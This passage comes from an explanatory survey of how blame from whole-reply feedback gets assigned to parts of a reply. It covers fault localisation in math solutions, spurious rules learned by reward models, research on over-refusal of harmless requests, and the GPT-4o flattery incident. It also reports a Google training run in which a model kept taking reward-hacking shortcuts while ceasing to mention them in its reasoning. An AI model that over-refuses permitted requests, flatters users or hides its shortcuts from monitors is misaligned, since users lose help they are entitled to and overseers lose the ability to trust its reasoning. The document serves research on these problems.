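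A softmax-weighted sum penalizes that shortcut more. For a wrong solution with five openings scored 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, max pooling gives V = 1, so training has nothing left to correct. The softmax-weighted sum with α = 0.2 gives V = 0.97, so training pushes the earlier scores up slightly. With α = 1, V is only 0.40 and the push is strong. But it also raises the scores of openings that come before the error, and only correct solutions with similar openings can counteract it. The experiments showed this trade-off, with a higher α improving results on the harder problem sets, where errors are common, and worsening them on the easiest set.

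Jia and colleagues also hold the weights wᵢ fixed when they compute each update. If the weights were not fixed, a rejection of the ibuprofen reply at α = 0.2 would push the score of sentence 2 up with a strength of 1.17 instead of 0.77 and push the other three scores slightly down. An early wrong guess could then reinforce itself. In one comparison, fixing the weights raised the average error-location score from 62.5 to 64.3.

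That score, called F1, combines how often the model identifies the first wrong step in a wrong solution with how often it finds no error in a correct one. The test solutions come from the four problem sets in ProcessBench, where people had marked the first error in each wrong solution.

The rival methods assign blame differently. ImplicitPRM puts the same pressure on every step. MathShepherd has a language model continue the solution many times from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer, which can blame a sound step for later mistakes. SCAN and OmegaPRM refine this sampling, and PQM ranks steps using an estimate of where the first error lies. All the models in the table below started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

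| Method | Locating the first error (average F1) | Choosing the best of several answers (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| ImplicitPRM | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| MathShepherd | 27.8 | 53.8 |

The methods rank differently in the two columns. SCAN is second at choosing good answers but next to last at locating errors, so a model can judge whole solutions fairly well and still be poor at showing where they go wrong.

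Jia and colleagues' model had the best average but still missed many errors. It found the exact first error in 51% of wrong solutions on the easiest problems, but in only 11% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. PQM and ImplicitPRM both had higher F1 scores on that set.

Results were much better in another experiment. Jia and colleagues took 30,000 solutions in which people had marked the first error, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model using only whether each solution contained an error. It averaged 64.3, which was better than with mean or attention pooling and close to the score of the same model trained on the marked steps. The starting model, data and temperature differed from the first experiment, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. Cleaner labels probably explain little of it, because the score fell only slightly when a fifth of the solutions labeled correct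 contained errors.

The method also worked on step-by-step reasoning in 14 subjects, including law and health. Training on whole-solution labels gave an F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for step labels. But both models reported errors far too often. The one trained on whole-solution labels reported an error in 67% of the error-free solutions, and the one trained on step labels did so in 64%.

The best temperature was 0.03 for these subjects and 0.2 in the experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model. A developer with only thumbs-downs could not choose the temperature by checking how well the model locates faults, because that check requires some marked faults.

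### Recovering the parts of a total score

Early, Bewley and colleagues had already applied MIL to simulated agents in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022). Each bag is a whole run, or *trajectory*, and its label is the total reward. The network has to estimate how much each step contributed, and it pools these contributions by summing them. In all five tasks, the value of a step depends on what happened before it.

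| Task | How the agent earns its reward |
|---|---|
| Timer | A treasure zone costs a point per step until step 50 and earns a point per step after that |
| Moving | The treasure zone moves from side to side |
| Key | The treasure pays only if the agent has already collected a key |
| Charger | The treasure pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone |
| Lunar Lander | A spacecraft has to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover |

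On the Key task, a network that scored each step in isolation predicted the total with a squared error of 7.8, against 0.4 for the best all-round network, which carried a memory from step to step. Dosage advice is similarly hard to judge in isolation, because whether "take 400 mg" breaks a rule depends on the rest of the reply.

Early and colleagues compared two ways of using the memory. One network predicts the total reward directly, and the researchers estimate each step's reward from how much the prediction changes at that step. The other network predicts each step's reward and adds these up to get the total. On Lunar Lander, the first network had about a third of the second's error on the total but nearly 13 times its error on the step rewards.

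These errors affect agents trained on the predicted rewards. Agents trained with either network usually landed the spacecraft but almost never hovered. A third network, which added a direct link from the current step to its predicted reward, produced agents that reliably did both. On Timer and Lunar Lander, its agents outperformed agents trained with the true rewards.

A program generated the labels from a known formula, so these experiments didn't test human judgment. Early and colleagues did test noise by swapping labels between runs. In most cases, at least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before their best network performed as badly as the memoryless one with perfect labels. But a numerical total is much more informative than a thumbs-down. A score of 37 instead of 36 can show the effect of a single step, whereas a second fault in an already rejected reply leaves the thumbs-down unchanged.

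### A correct verdict for the wrong reason

Under the standard MIL assumption, a faulty part can cause a rejection, but the absence of a harmless part cannot. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested whether popular models satisfy this assumption. They adapted the unit test from programming, in which a small artificial case checks one property of a program.

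In the main test, a bag is positive if it contains an item from either of two recognizable groups. Every negative training bag contains a conspicuous harmless item that no positive training bag has. A model can therefore predict the training labels by detecting either the positive items or the absence of the conspicuous item. In the test bags, the conspicuous item appears only in positive bags, which doesn't affect a model that learned to detect positive items.

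The equivalent for feedback would be a training set in which every accepted reply ends with "Hope that helps!" and no rejected reply does. A model could learn to reject anything without that ending. It would then approve a false claim if the reply ended with the phrase.

Raff and Holt measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive bag a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Four popular designs, including attention pooling, scored 1.0 in training and 0.0 on the test, so they ranked every test pair the wrong way round. A fifth design never learned the training data. Max pooling passed with a test AUC of 1.0, as did CausalMIL, a more recent design built around the standard assumption.

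Raff and Holt warn that their tests can show that a model is faulty but not that it is sound, and an older method designed to ignore the MIL assumption also passed. In another test, a bag was positive only if it contained two different kinds of item, and the max-pooling model's AUC fell to 0.0 while attention pooling scored 1.0. A reply can likewise be faulty only because of a combination of sentences, as when one recommends taking a pill with food and another recommends an empty stomach, though neither is a fault by itself.

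Attention pooling is still used to judge AI output. *Safe responses matter* (2026) treats a response as a bag of tokens and uses a form of attention to predict whether the response is harmful. Raff and Holt's result means that accurate verdicts alone do not establish that this detector has found the harmful tokens, though it does not show that the detector uses the wrong evidence.

### From mathematical steps to behavioral rules

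Some behavioral faults occur in specific words or passages, and attempts to locate them have had mixed success. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) used attention weights from a model trained on sentence-level labels to find toxic language. The method found 78% of one-word toxic passages but only 16% of longer ones in full, because most of the attention fell on a single word. It might therefore pick out "obviously" in a condescending sentence and miss the rest. *MUTEX* (2026) tested a method for Urdu that selects a small set of words from which a model can still predict that a sentence is toxic. Its F1 for finding the toxic words was 53.8%, 6.2% below that of models trained on text with the toxic passages marked.

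Results for false claims are harder to interpret. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, trained a detector on short answers labeled only as right or wrong. The detector pools the highest-scoring tokens, about a tenth of the answer, and judged whole answers better than earlier detectors did. Yet using only the last token worked almost as well, with an AUC of 0.890 against 0.897 in one test and 0.873 against 0.903 in another. A language model's internal representation of the last token can summarize everything before it, so the detector's success is weak evidence that it finds the false words. Niu and colleagues give an example of locating those words but don't measure how accurately the detector does so.

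Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, measured how well a trained model locates the fault. They wanted a model that could flag unsafe text while an assistant was still writing it, but their training labels covered whole responses. To find where each unsafe response went wrong, they had several language models continue it from every token. They flagged a token if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe and another language model classified the text up to that token as unsafe. They added the second condition because a model may turn a harmless opening into something harmful. In nearly 86% of 813 responses, the first token flagged by the trained model fell in the sentence that people had marked. This is the most encouraging result for behavioral rules, though Zhao and colleagues removed responses on which the annotators disagreed, and their method relied on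 models that could already recognize unsafe text.

Finding the faulty sentence doesn't identify the rule it broke. "Everybody knows it cannot upset your stomach" is both condescending and false, and a network with one score per sentence would flag it without distinguishing the two faults. Scoring each sentence separately on four rules would turn a ten-sentence reply into a bag of 40 instances and bring back the harder problem of learning a separate test for each rule. Even with perfect scores for every rule, it would remain unclear how later training should divide the blame among the reply's words.

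Locating the *first* fault is also less useful outside mathematics. In a mathematical solution, a wrong step usually undermines the steps that follow, so finding it explains the wrong answer. But a condescending opening doesn't affect whether the next sentence is true, and the user may have overlooked it and objected to a false claim further down.

Mean pooling, which blames every sentence equally, is reasonable for excess length.

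A missing caveat is the hardest fault to locate. A network that scores each sentence separately and takes the maximum cannot represent the rule that dosage advice needs a caveat, since "take 400 mg" gets the same score with or without one elsewhere. Attention pooling can learn this rule. Raff and Holt's test counts reliance on a missing item as an error, but here it would be correct. The largest weights might then fall on the caveats in acceptable replies, and the rejected replies would have no such sentence to highlight.

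Jia and colleagues score successively longer openings of a solution. Scoring a reply this way would give the omission a location of sorts. The assistant can add a caveat until the reply ends, so only the complete reply definitely breaks the rule. A correct model would therefore give low scores up to the last sentence and a high score there. Max pooling produced the same pattern when it failed on mathematics, so one could not tell from the scores alone whether the model had recognized the missing caveat or had only learned to judge whole replies.

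## What false rules does a model learn when the blame lands in the wrong place?

A person reading a fault detector's output can overrule it when it flags the wrong sentence, but nobody does this for individual updates during training. The assistant learns to produce less of whatever the training signal penalizes, so a misplaced penalty can teach it a rule that its developer never wrote.

### Spurious and overbroad rules

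Suppose the replies that give a dose without a caveat also tend to open with "Quick answer:". After enough thumbs-downs, the assistant might learn to avoid that opening. This would be a *spurious rule*, which forbids a harmless feature that happened to accompany violations. Or the assistant might learn never to state a dose. This would be an *overbroad rule*, which forbids the real violation but also much acceptable behavior, such as giving a dose with a proper caveat.

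Both false rules fit the rejected replies as well as the correct rule does. Two new replies are enough to tell all three apart.

| New reply | Correct rule: no dose without a caveat | Spurious rule: no "Quick answer:" | Overbroad rule: no doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Quick answer: take 200 to 400 mg with food, but not if you have had an ulcer." | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "Take 400 mg." | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

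The overbroad rule and the spurious rule both forbid the acceptable reply, so a developer who tests only acceptable replies can tell that the model learned a false rule, but not which one. Testing "Take 400 mg" distinguishes them because it breaks the real rule without the feature that used to accompany the violation. The overbroad rule still forbids this reply, but the spurious rule allows it.

An overbroad rule prevents the violation but makes the assistant less useful, and a developer who counts only violations will mistake it for a success. A spurious rule may do nothing to prevent the violation. A real model can learn a mix of both, in which case the test gives rates instead of a yes or no.

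### Why a conspicuous feature attracts the blame

Reward models can make the same mistake when they learn from comparisons. Researchers call this *causal confusion*. The model predicts people's choices correctly, but it relies on a feature that merely accompanies the real cause.

A very simple reward model shows how this happens. It subtracts a penalty from each reply's score:

penalty = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

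Here x₁ measures how strongly the model registers a missing caveat, x₂ measures how strongly it registers the opening "Quick answer:", and training sets the weights w₁ and w₂. In the preference data, every losing reply has both features and every winning reply has neither. Any division of the penalty between the two features predicts the choices equally well, so the data do not show which feature made the replies lose.

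The training procedure determines how the penalty is split between the features. Each update changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature. Suppose the model represents the opening three times as strongly as the missing caveat, with x₁ = 1 for the caveat and x₂ = 3 for the opening. If both weights start at zero, w₂ will always be three times w₁, so the penalty will be w₁ + 9w₁, with nine tenths of it falling on the opening.

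An assistant trained against this reward model can avoid 90% of the penalty by deleting two words, without adding a caveat. More comparisons of the same kind would make the reward model more confident but leave the 9-to-1 split unchanged. A large neural network is not this simple, but such comparisons still don't determine whether it should penalize the stock phrase or the missing caveat. The phrase is also probably easier for it to detect.

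### Refusing harmless requests

The best-measured false rules concern refusals. Developers commonly teach a model to decline harmful requests by training it on examples that pair each request with a refusal. The refusal applies to the whole request, so the example doesn't show which words made the request harmful. One result is *over-refusal*, in which the model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

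*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors would pose as real customers. Making a video and the phrase "Can you help me" are both harmless, but training associates them with refusal. Xue and colleagues call such cues *refusal triggers*.

To isolate the triggers, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests, removing the harm and keeping everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it. They also produced versions progressively less like the original, and the least similar asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

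The main experiments used an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model modified to rarely refuse. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the requests with the harm removed. After training on refusals alone, it refused 100% of them and 96% of the most distant versions.

The 100% figure is weaker evidence for triggers than it looks, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything. A more informative second run gave harmful requests with refusals only 20% of the training weight and harmless requests with helpful answers the other 80%. The model then refused 71% of the harm-removed requests but 45% of the most distant versions, so requests closer to the harmful originals were more likely to be wrongly refused.

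The usual remedy is to add harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared two sets of them. One was Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions and answers. The other had only 248 examples, which were built from the harm-removed requests and serve as contrast examples for the refusal triggers.

| Test | Before safety training | Refusals plus 22,000 generic examples | Refusals plus 248 matched examples |
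|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests refused* | | | |
| Grade-school math | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database coding (SQL) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench, hard prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| *Harmful requests not refused* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% |
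| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

With the generic examples, the model refused nearly every harmful request, but it also refused 95.75% of grade-school math questions, so its refusals are little evidence that it understood harm. With the matched examples, it learned a real distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but its rule was still too broad. It refused 97% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench and 56% of the harmless ones.

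The math result is hard to explain by individual cues. Xue and colleagues suggest that technical subjects contain words such as "inject" and "drop", which sound dangerous but which the model easily learns to treat as harmless once it has seen suitable examples. This may be true of database code, but it doesn't fit word problems for schoolchildren. None of the 248 matched examples were math problems, so they can't have taught the model one by one which cues in math problems are harmless.

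A more likely explanation is that the generic examples made the task too easy. The model could tell the two training sets apart by style or subject, without considering harm, and would then refuse anything that didn't look like Alpaca. Some models in Raff and Holt's artificial tests took a similar shortcut. With matched examples, harm is nearly the only difference between the two sets. Xue and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

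The contrast examples had to match the original requests closely. When they were built from versions that had lost a detail, the refusal rate on everyday requests rose from 21% to 55%, almost as high as with the 22,000 generic examples.

The matched examples also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, the share it failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The increase was larger when Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and an automatic check rewards the acceptable ones, an approach related to OpenAI's rule-based rewards. Switching from generic to matched examples then cut refusals on the harmless half of JailbreakBench from 67% to 18%, but raised failures on SORRY-Bench from 8% to 25%. Every figure for harmless requests in the table above is higher than before safety training, although Xue and colleagues write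 that their method brings over-refusal below its starting level. That did happen on a few tests with other training methods.

All the models were small and are now old, and the scoring was crude. A program looked for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counted any response without one as an answer. It would have missed refusals in unusual words and counted vague, useless replies to harmful requests as safety failures, so the matched examples could have reduced safety less than the figures suggest.

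### Similar prompts and stock refusals

Two other explanations of over-refusal don't start from particular cues. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, attribute it to similarity between prompts during learning. Training on one prompt changes the model's weights, which also changes its behavior on other prompts. In simplified form,

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where x is a harmful prompt in the training data and x′ is any other prompt. K is large when the model's responses to the two prompts depend on its weights in similar ways.

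Lu and colleagues measured K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 that only sound harmful (such as a question about how to kill a Python process) and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between harmful and harmful-sounding prompts was high throughout safety training. The training therefore didn't teach the model to distinguish them, and refusals of both rose together. Partway through, the probability of refusing even an ordinary question about how hurricanes form reached about 10%.

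To reduce over-refusal, Lu and colleagues add a stage before safety training. It pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and prompts that only sound harmful, so that learning to refuse the harmful ones has less effect on the others. They report less over-refusal on five benchmarks, with little loss of safety or general ability. One of the five, XSTest, also supplied the harmful-sounding prompts for the added stage, so the other four are a fairer test.

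Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, look at the response instead of the request. A typical refusal in a training set opens with a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then explains why. Kim and Kim kept the harmful requests the same and varied only the responses. They trained four models on 256 of these requests plus 1,024 ordinary instructions, then had another language model judge whether the trained models genuinely answered new requests. These are the results for Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters:

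| What the training responses to harmful requests contained | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Harmless OKTest requests answered | Harmful requests answered, on two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% and 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 46% | 2% and 4% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then explanation | 55% | 55% | 2% and 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 2% and 6% |
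| Explanation only, naming the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% and 5% |

The model trained on stock refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. The one trained on explanations alone gave instructions, but still refused a request to blow up a house. The polite opening in the second row has nothing to do with refusing, but it did almost as much damage as the stock refusal. The damage therefore seems to come more from repeating a fixed opening than from what the opening means.

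Kim and Kim also tested whether a model can learn to link a stock refusal to a single word. Each of their harmful requests contained one of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". In each of five training sets, they chose one word and added the stock refusal only to the roughly 51 responses to requests containing it. They then tried 50 harmless requests for each word.

The clearest result was for "shoot". The model trained on explanations alone answered 88% of the harmless "shoot" requests, and attaching the refusal to "shoot" reduced this to 72%. Attaching it to any of the other words left the figure at 88% or 90%. This is direct evidence that a model can learn to associate a harmless word with refusal from the examples the word appears in. For "money", compliance fell from 60% to 36% when the refusal was attached to "money", but it also fell to 42% when the refusal was attached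 to any other word, so most of the drop was not specific to the word. For "kill", compliance fell only from 82% to 76%, or three requests out of 50.

### Which explanation does the evidence favor?

Much of the evidence fits more than one account. Xue and colleagues found that, in a model's internal representations, the harmless requests it rejected were closer to the refusal triggers than the requests it answered were. They take this as support for the trigger account, but Lu and colleagues' account would predict much the same result.

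Kim and Kim's comparison separates the explanations better because the harmful requests were identical in every condition. The requests contained the same cues and were equally similar to other prompts at the start of training, yet the model answered from 39% to 80% of the harmless XSTest requests, depending on the condition. The wording of the refusal must therefore contribute. It can't be the only cause, since the model with the best wording still failed to answer 20% of the harmless requests on XSTest and 28% on OKTest. Xue and colleagues kept the same harmful requests and refusals but changed the harmless examples, and nearly eliminated refusals of math questions, an improvement that the wording of the refusals can't explain.

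The accounts may also describe parts of one process. The full version of Lu and colleagues' formula includes a term for the response the model is learning. If every refusal begins with the same words, each harmful example raises the probability of those words, and the effects on similar prompts add up. The effects are more spread out when responses begin in many different ways. This would explain why even "Thank you for asking!" increased over-refusal, though neither paper tested the combined account.

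Individual words also affect whether more recent models refuse harmless requests. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) studied eight models, including members of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. They took harmless requests that each model tended to refuse and replaced one influential word with a harmless-sounding synonym. This lowered the refusal rate by between 3 and 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by no more than 2 points. In a test on one model, they also added an irrelevant but alarming word to the end of harmless requests that the model almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than when they added a neutral word.

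These results show that models don't respond only to what a request means. They don't show where the sensitivity came from, because Zhang and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary the training. They also don't settle whether models respond to cues or to similarity with training prompts, because changing a word may also change which of those prompts the request resembles.

The size of the problem depends heavily on the training recipe. Lu and colleagues combined 20,000 Alpaca examples with 1,000 refusals and saw refusal rates above 20% on harmful-sounding prompts, far below the 99.9% that Xue and colleagues recorded on hard prompts with a similar number of Alpaca examples. The tests and models differed, but not every mixture of refusals and generic examples produces a rate as high as 99.9%.

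### Flattery in GPT-4o

Laboratory experiments can change one thing at a time. In a commercial product, the developer usually has to work out afterwards what went wrong.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model too agreeable. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which the assistant appeared to be "proud" of a user for coming off medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

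The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this was one of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and the user ratings probably amplified the shift. Results from the standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery and launched the update anyway.

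Misplaced blame could explain this, if users gave a thumbs-down to replies that corrected them rudely and the model learned not to correct people. But OpenAI's account doesn't establish that, and the ratings may have been attributed correctly. If users gave a thumbs-up because they enjoyed being agreed with, a model that learned to agree with them was responding to the real cause of the ratings, and the fault lay in rewarding what users enjoy. The two possibilities call for different remedies, because finer labels would help with misplaced blame, but a more detailed record of what pleases users would only make the model better at flattery.

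### Goblins in ChatGPT

Credit can also land in the wrong place. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies.

The first clue came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the assistant to be playful. It accounted for only 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in other replies. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with either word higher.

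This comparison shows that the reward favored replies that mentioned creatures. Replies with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so it doesn't quite show that the reward model treated creatures as a sign of playfulness. In either case, the model in training learned to mention creatures, because a reward for a playful reply raises the probability of all its words, and "goblin" was apparently easy to repeat.

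During training, mentions of goblins also rose in replies without the Nerdy instruction, by nearly the same proportion as in replies with it, although the reward applied only to replies with it. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred between the two, and describes a loop that could have strengthened it. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples, so the model can learn to imitate a verbal tic that earlier earned a reward. The training data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. But OpenAI reports no run in which it removed the Nerdy reward, kept everything else the same and measured the habit in replies without the instruction, so the transfer remains a well-supported inference.

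OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so it still had the habit and needed an explicit instruction to suppress it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes making such investigations more exact by measuring how much each training pressure contributes to a trait's spread.

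### Hidden shortcuts at Google

The strongest evidence of misplaced blame comes from a small training run at Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of *reward hacking*, earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. In this run, the training signal depended on the written reasoning and put direct pressure on it.

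Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the account of the run in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those solution features are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who judged progress by the words in the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

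The two-reply test identifies the spurious rule the model had learned, which was not to mention shortcuts. Mentioning them is harmless and helps anyone supervising the model. The model stopped doing so but kept taking shortcuts, which was the real violation.

This case shows misattribution, at least for the model's silence about hacking. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training signal, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The comparison doesn't explain why shortcuts became more common, which may have happened for other reasons. It also rests on a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect in a large run is uncertain.

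Similar accidents have happened with larger models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT) to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. The exposure is established, but any effect on what the model wrote is an inference.

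Leaving the reasoning out of the training signal may not fully solve the problem. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalizing something only in a model's final output can also suppress it in the reasoning. The same network produces both, so training on one can affect the other.

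## Does judging each rule separately remove the ambiguity?

Misplaced blame starts with a verdict that doesn't identify the broken rule. A developer can avoid such verdicts by asking about each rule separately. Each answer is a *rule-level label*, a verdict on whether a response broke one named rule. The thumbs-down on the ibuprofen reply was consistent with all sixteen combinations of broken and unbroken rules. Four rule-level labels (for the caveat, false claims, condescension and length) reduce these to the right combination only if every label is correct, and they explain the thumbs-down only if the list includes the rule that mattered to the user.

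### Sparrow's 23 rules

DeepMind made the first full attempt to have each rule judged separately when it built Sparrow, a conversational assistant that answers questions and can look up evidence on the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow's 23 rules, which include bans on threats and on financial advice. Each rule is short and makes sense without the others. Google had already collected labels for individual rules for an earlier assistant, LaMDA, but hadn't used them to correct or evaluate it one rule at a time.

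Sparrow's raters had two tasks. In one, they picked the best of several candidate replies, which is a holistic comparison. In the other, *adversarial probing*, a rater saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether it had, so it was clear which rule each verdict concerned. Probing also produced violations that are rare in normal conversations. For example, raters who looked for harm in general seldom elicited financial advice, even though their instructions mentioned it.

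The researchers used these labels to train a reward model that takes a dialogue and the text of a rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule somewhere in the dialogue. One network handles all 23 rules. The underlying language model can already recognize many threats and insults, so the network can get much of the test for a violation from the rule's wording instead of learning it from verdicts alone.

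The rule-level records also showed where training had failed. Sparrow broke the targeted rule in only 8% of probing conversations, but training had not helped with the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. They had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being, and web searches often turned up convincing support for medical answers and even for stereotypes. Sparrow also still learned partly from raters' overall comparisons of replies, and many of these raters had never worked with the rules and may have picked replies that broke them.

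### Specific rules against one general rule

To measure the benefit of the detailed rules, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 dialogues with an earlier version of the assistant. In 538 of them, raters tried to make the assistant break one specific rule. In the other 540, they tried to make it break a single general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then judged the dialogues against all the rules, with two people judging each dialogue on each rule. To avoid fatigue, each person judged a dialogue on at most five rules.

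The researchers measured how well the raters agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The researchers combined the answers on the specific rules into one verdict on whether the dialogue broke any of them. Alpha was 0.53 for this verdict and 0.37 for the general rule on the same dialogues, so raters disagreed 47% as often as chance would predict with the specific rules and 63% as often with only the general one.

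Labels for specific rules also made better training data. The researchers trained two classifiers on 70% of the 538 dialogues and tested how well each predicted whether a dialogue in the remaining 30% broke any rule. The general classifier learned from one label per dialogue, which was "unsafe" if the dialogue broke any rule. The rule-based classifier learned from a separate label for each rule. Its score for a test dialogue was the highest probability it gave to any rule being broken, which is max pooling with the rules as instances. The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random rule-breaking dialogue above a random acceptable one.

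| Measure | Specific rules | One general rule or label |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (alpha) | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| AUC with all the training dialogues | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| AUC with half the training dialogues | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The rule-based classifier, trained on about 190 dialogues, outperformed the general one, trained on about 380. But the test set had only about 160 dialogues, and the classifiers differed in more than their labels. The rule-based classifier was given the text of each rule and answered a question about it, while the general one was given no rule and used a newly trained output layer. Some of the gain may come from the wording of the rules rather than the finer labels.

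An alpha of 0.53 also leaves a lot of disagreement. Glaese and colleagues reproduce a discussion they had about a user who asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend. One researcher thought Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it hadn't, and a third noticed a different flaw. They concluded that Sparrow had followed the rule under discussion but might have broken another.

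### Turning rules into a reward

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that when people ranked whole responses, some favored replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries. OpenAI replaced the human raters with a *judge*, a language model that decides whether a response meets a criterion.

The method begins by splitting the desired behavior into *propositions*, which are yes/no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology". The researchers wrote 21 of them. The judge reads the conversation and considers one proposition at a time, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a number called a *feature*. Each feature has a weight that sets how much it counts for or against the response. The weighted features are then added to the score from a reward model trained only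 on helpfulness:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here φᵢ is a feature and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose the person with the sore back asks how to forge a prescription for a stronger painkiller. The assistant replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. You should be ashamed of yourself." A simplified calculation with four propositions and invented numbers looks like this:

| Proposition | Judge's probability | Weight | Contribution |
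|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | 0.95 | +0.4 | +0.38 |
| States that it can't comply | 0.98 | +1.0 | +0.98 |
| Criticizes the user | 0.90 | −1.5 | −1.35 |
| Contains forbidden content | 0.02 | −3.0 | −0.06 |
| Total from the rules | | | −0.05 |

If the helpfulness score is 0.60, the reply gets 0.55 in total. Removing its scolding second sentence might lower the probability of criticism to 0.04, which would raise the total from the rules to 1.24. Even if the helpfulness model gives this plain refusal only 0.50, its total is 1.74, still higher than the scolding version's. A developer can also see from the table that the first version lost most of its points because of the scolding.

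To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues used pairs of responses that OpenAI's policy ranks in a known order. The loss for each pair is

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss for a pair is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. The plain refusal leads by 1.19, so this pair adds nothing to the loss. If the weight on criticism were −1.0, the lead would be only 0.76 and the loss 0.24, and fitting would make the weight more negative. For refusals of this kind, the real version uses 20 features, which are 15 propositions and the probabilities of five overall grades, from "ideal" to "disallowed". A language model wrote the responses for the pairs, including deliberately flawed ones. People labeled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the judge's instructions.

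In the main test, team members read responses without knowing which model had written them. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, 2ab/(a + b), so it is low if either is low.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
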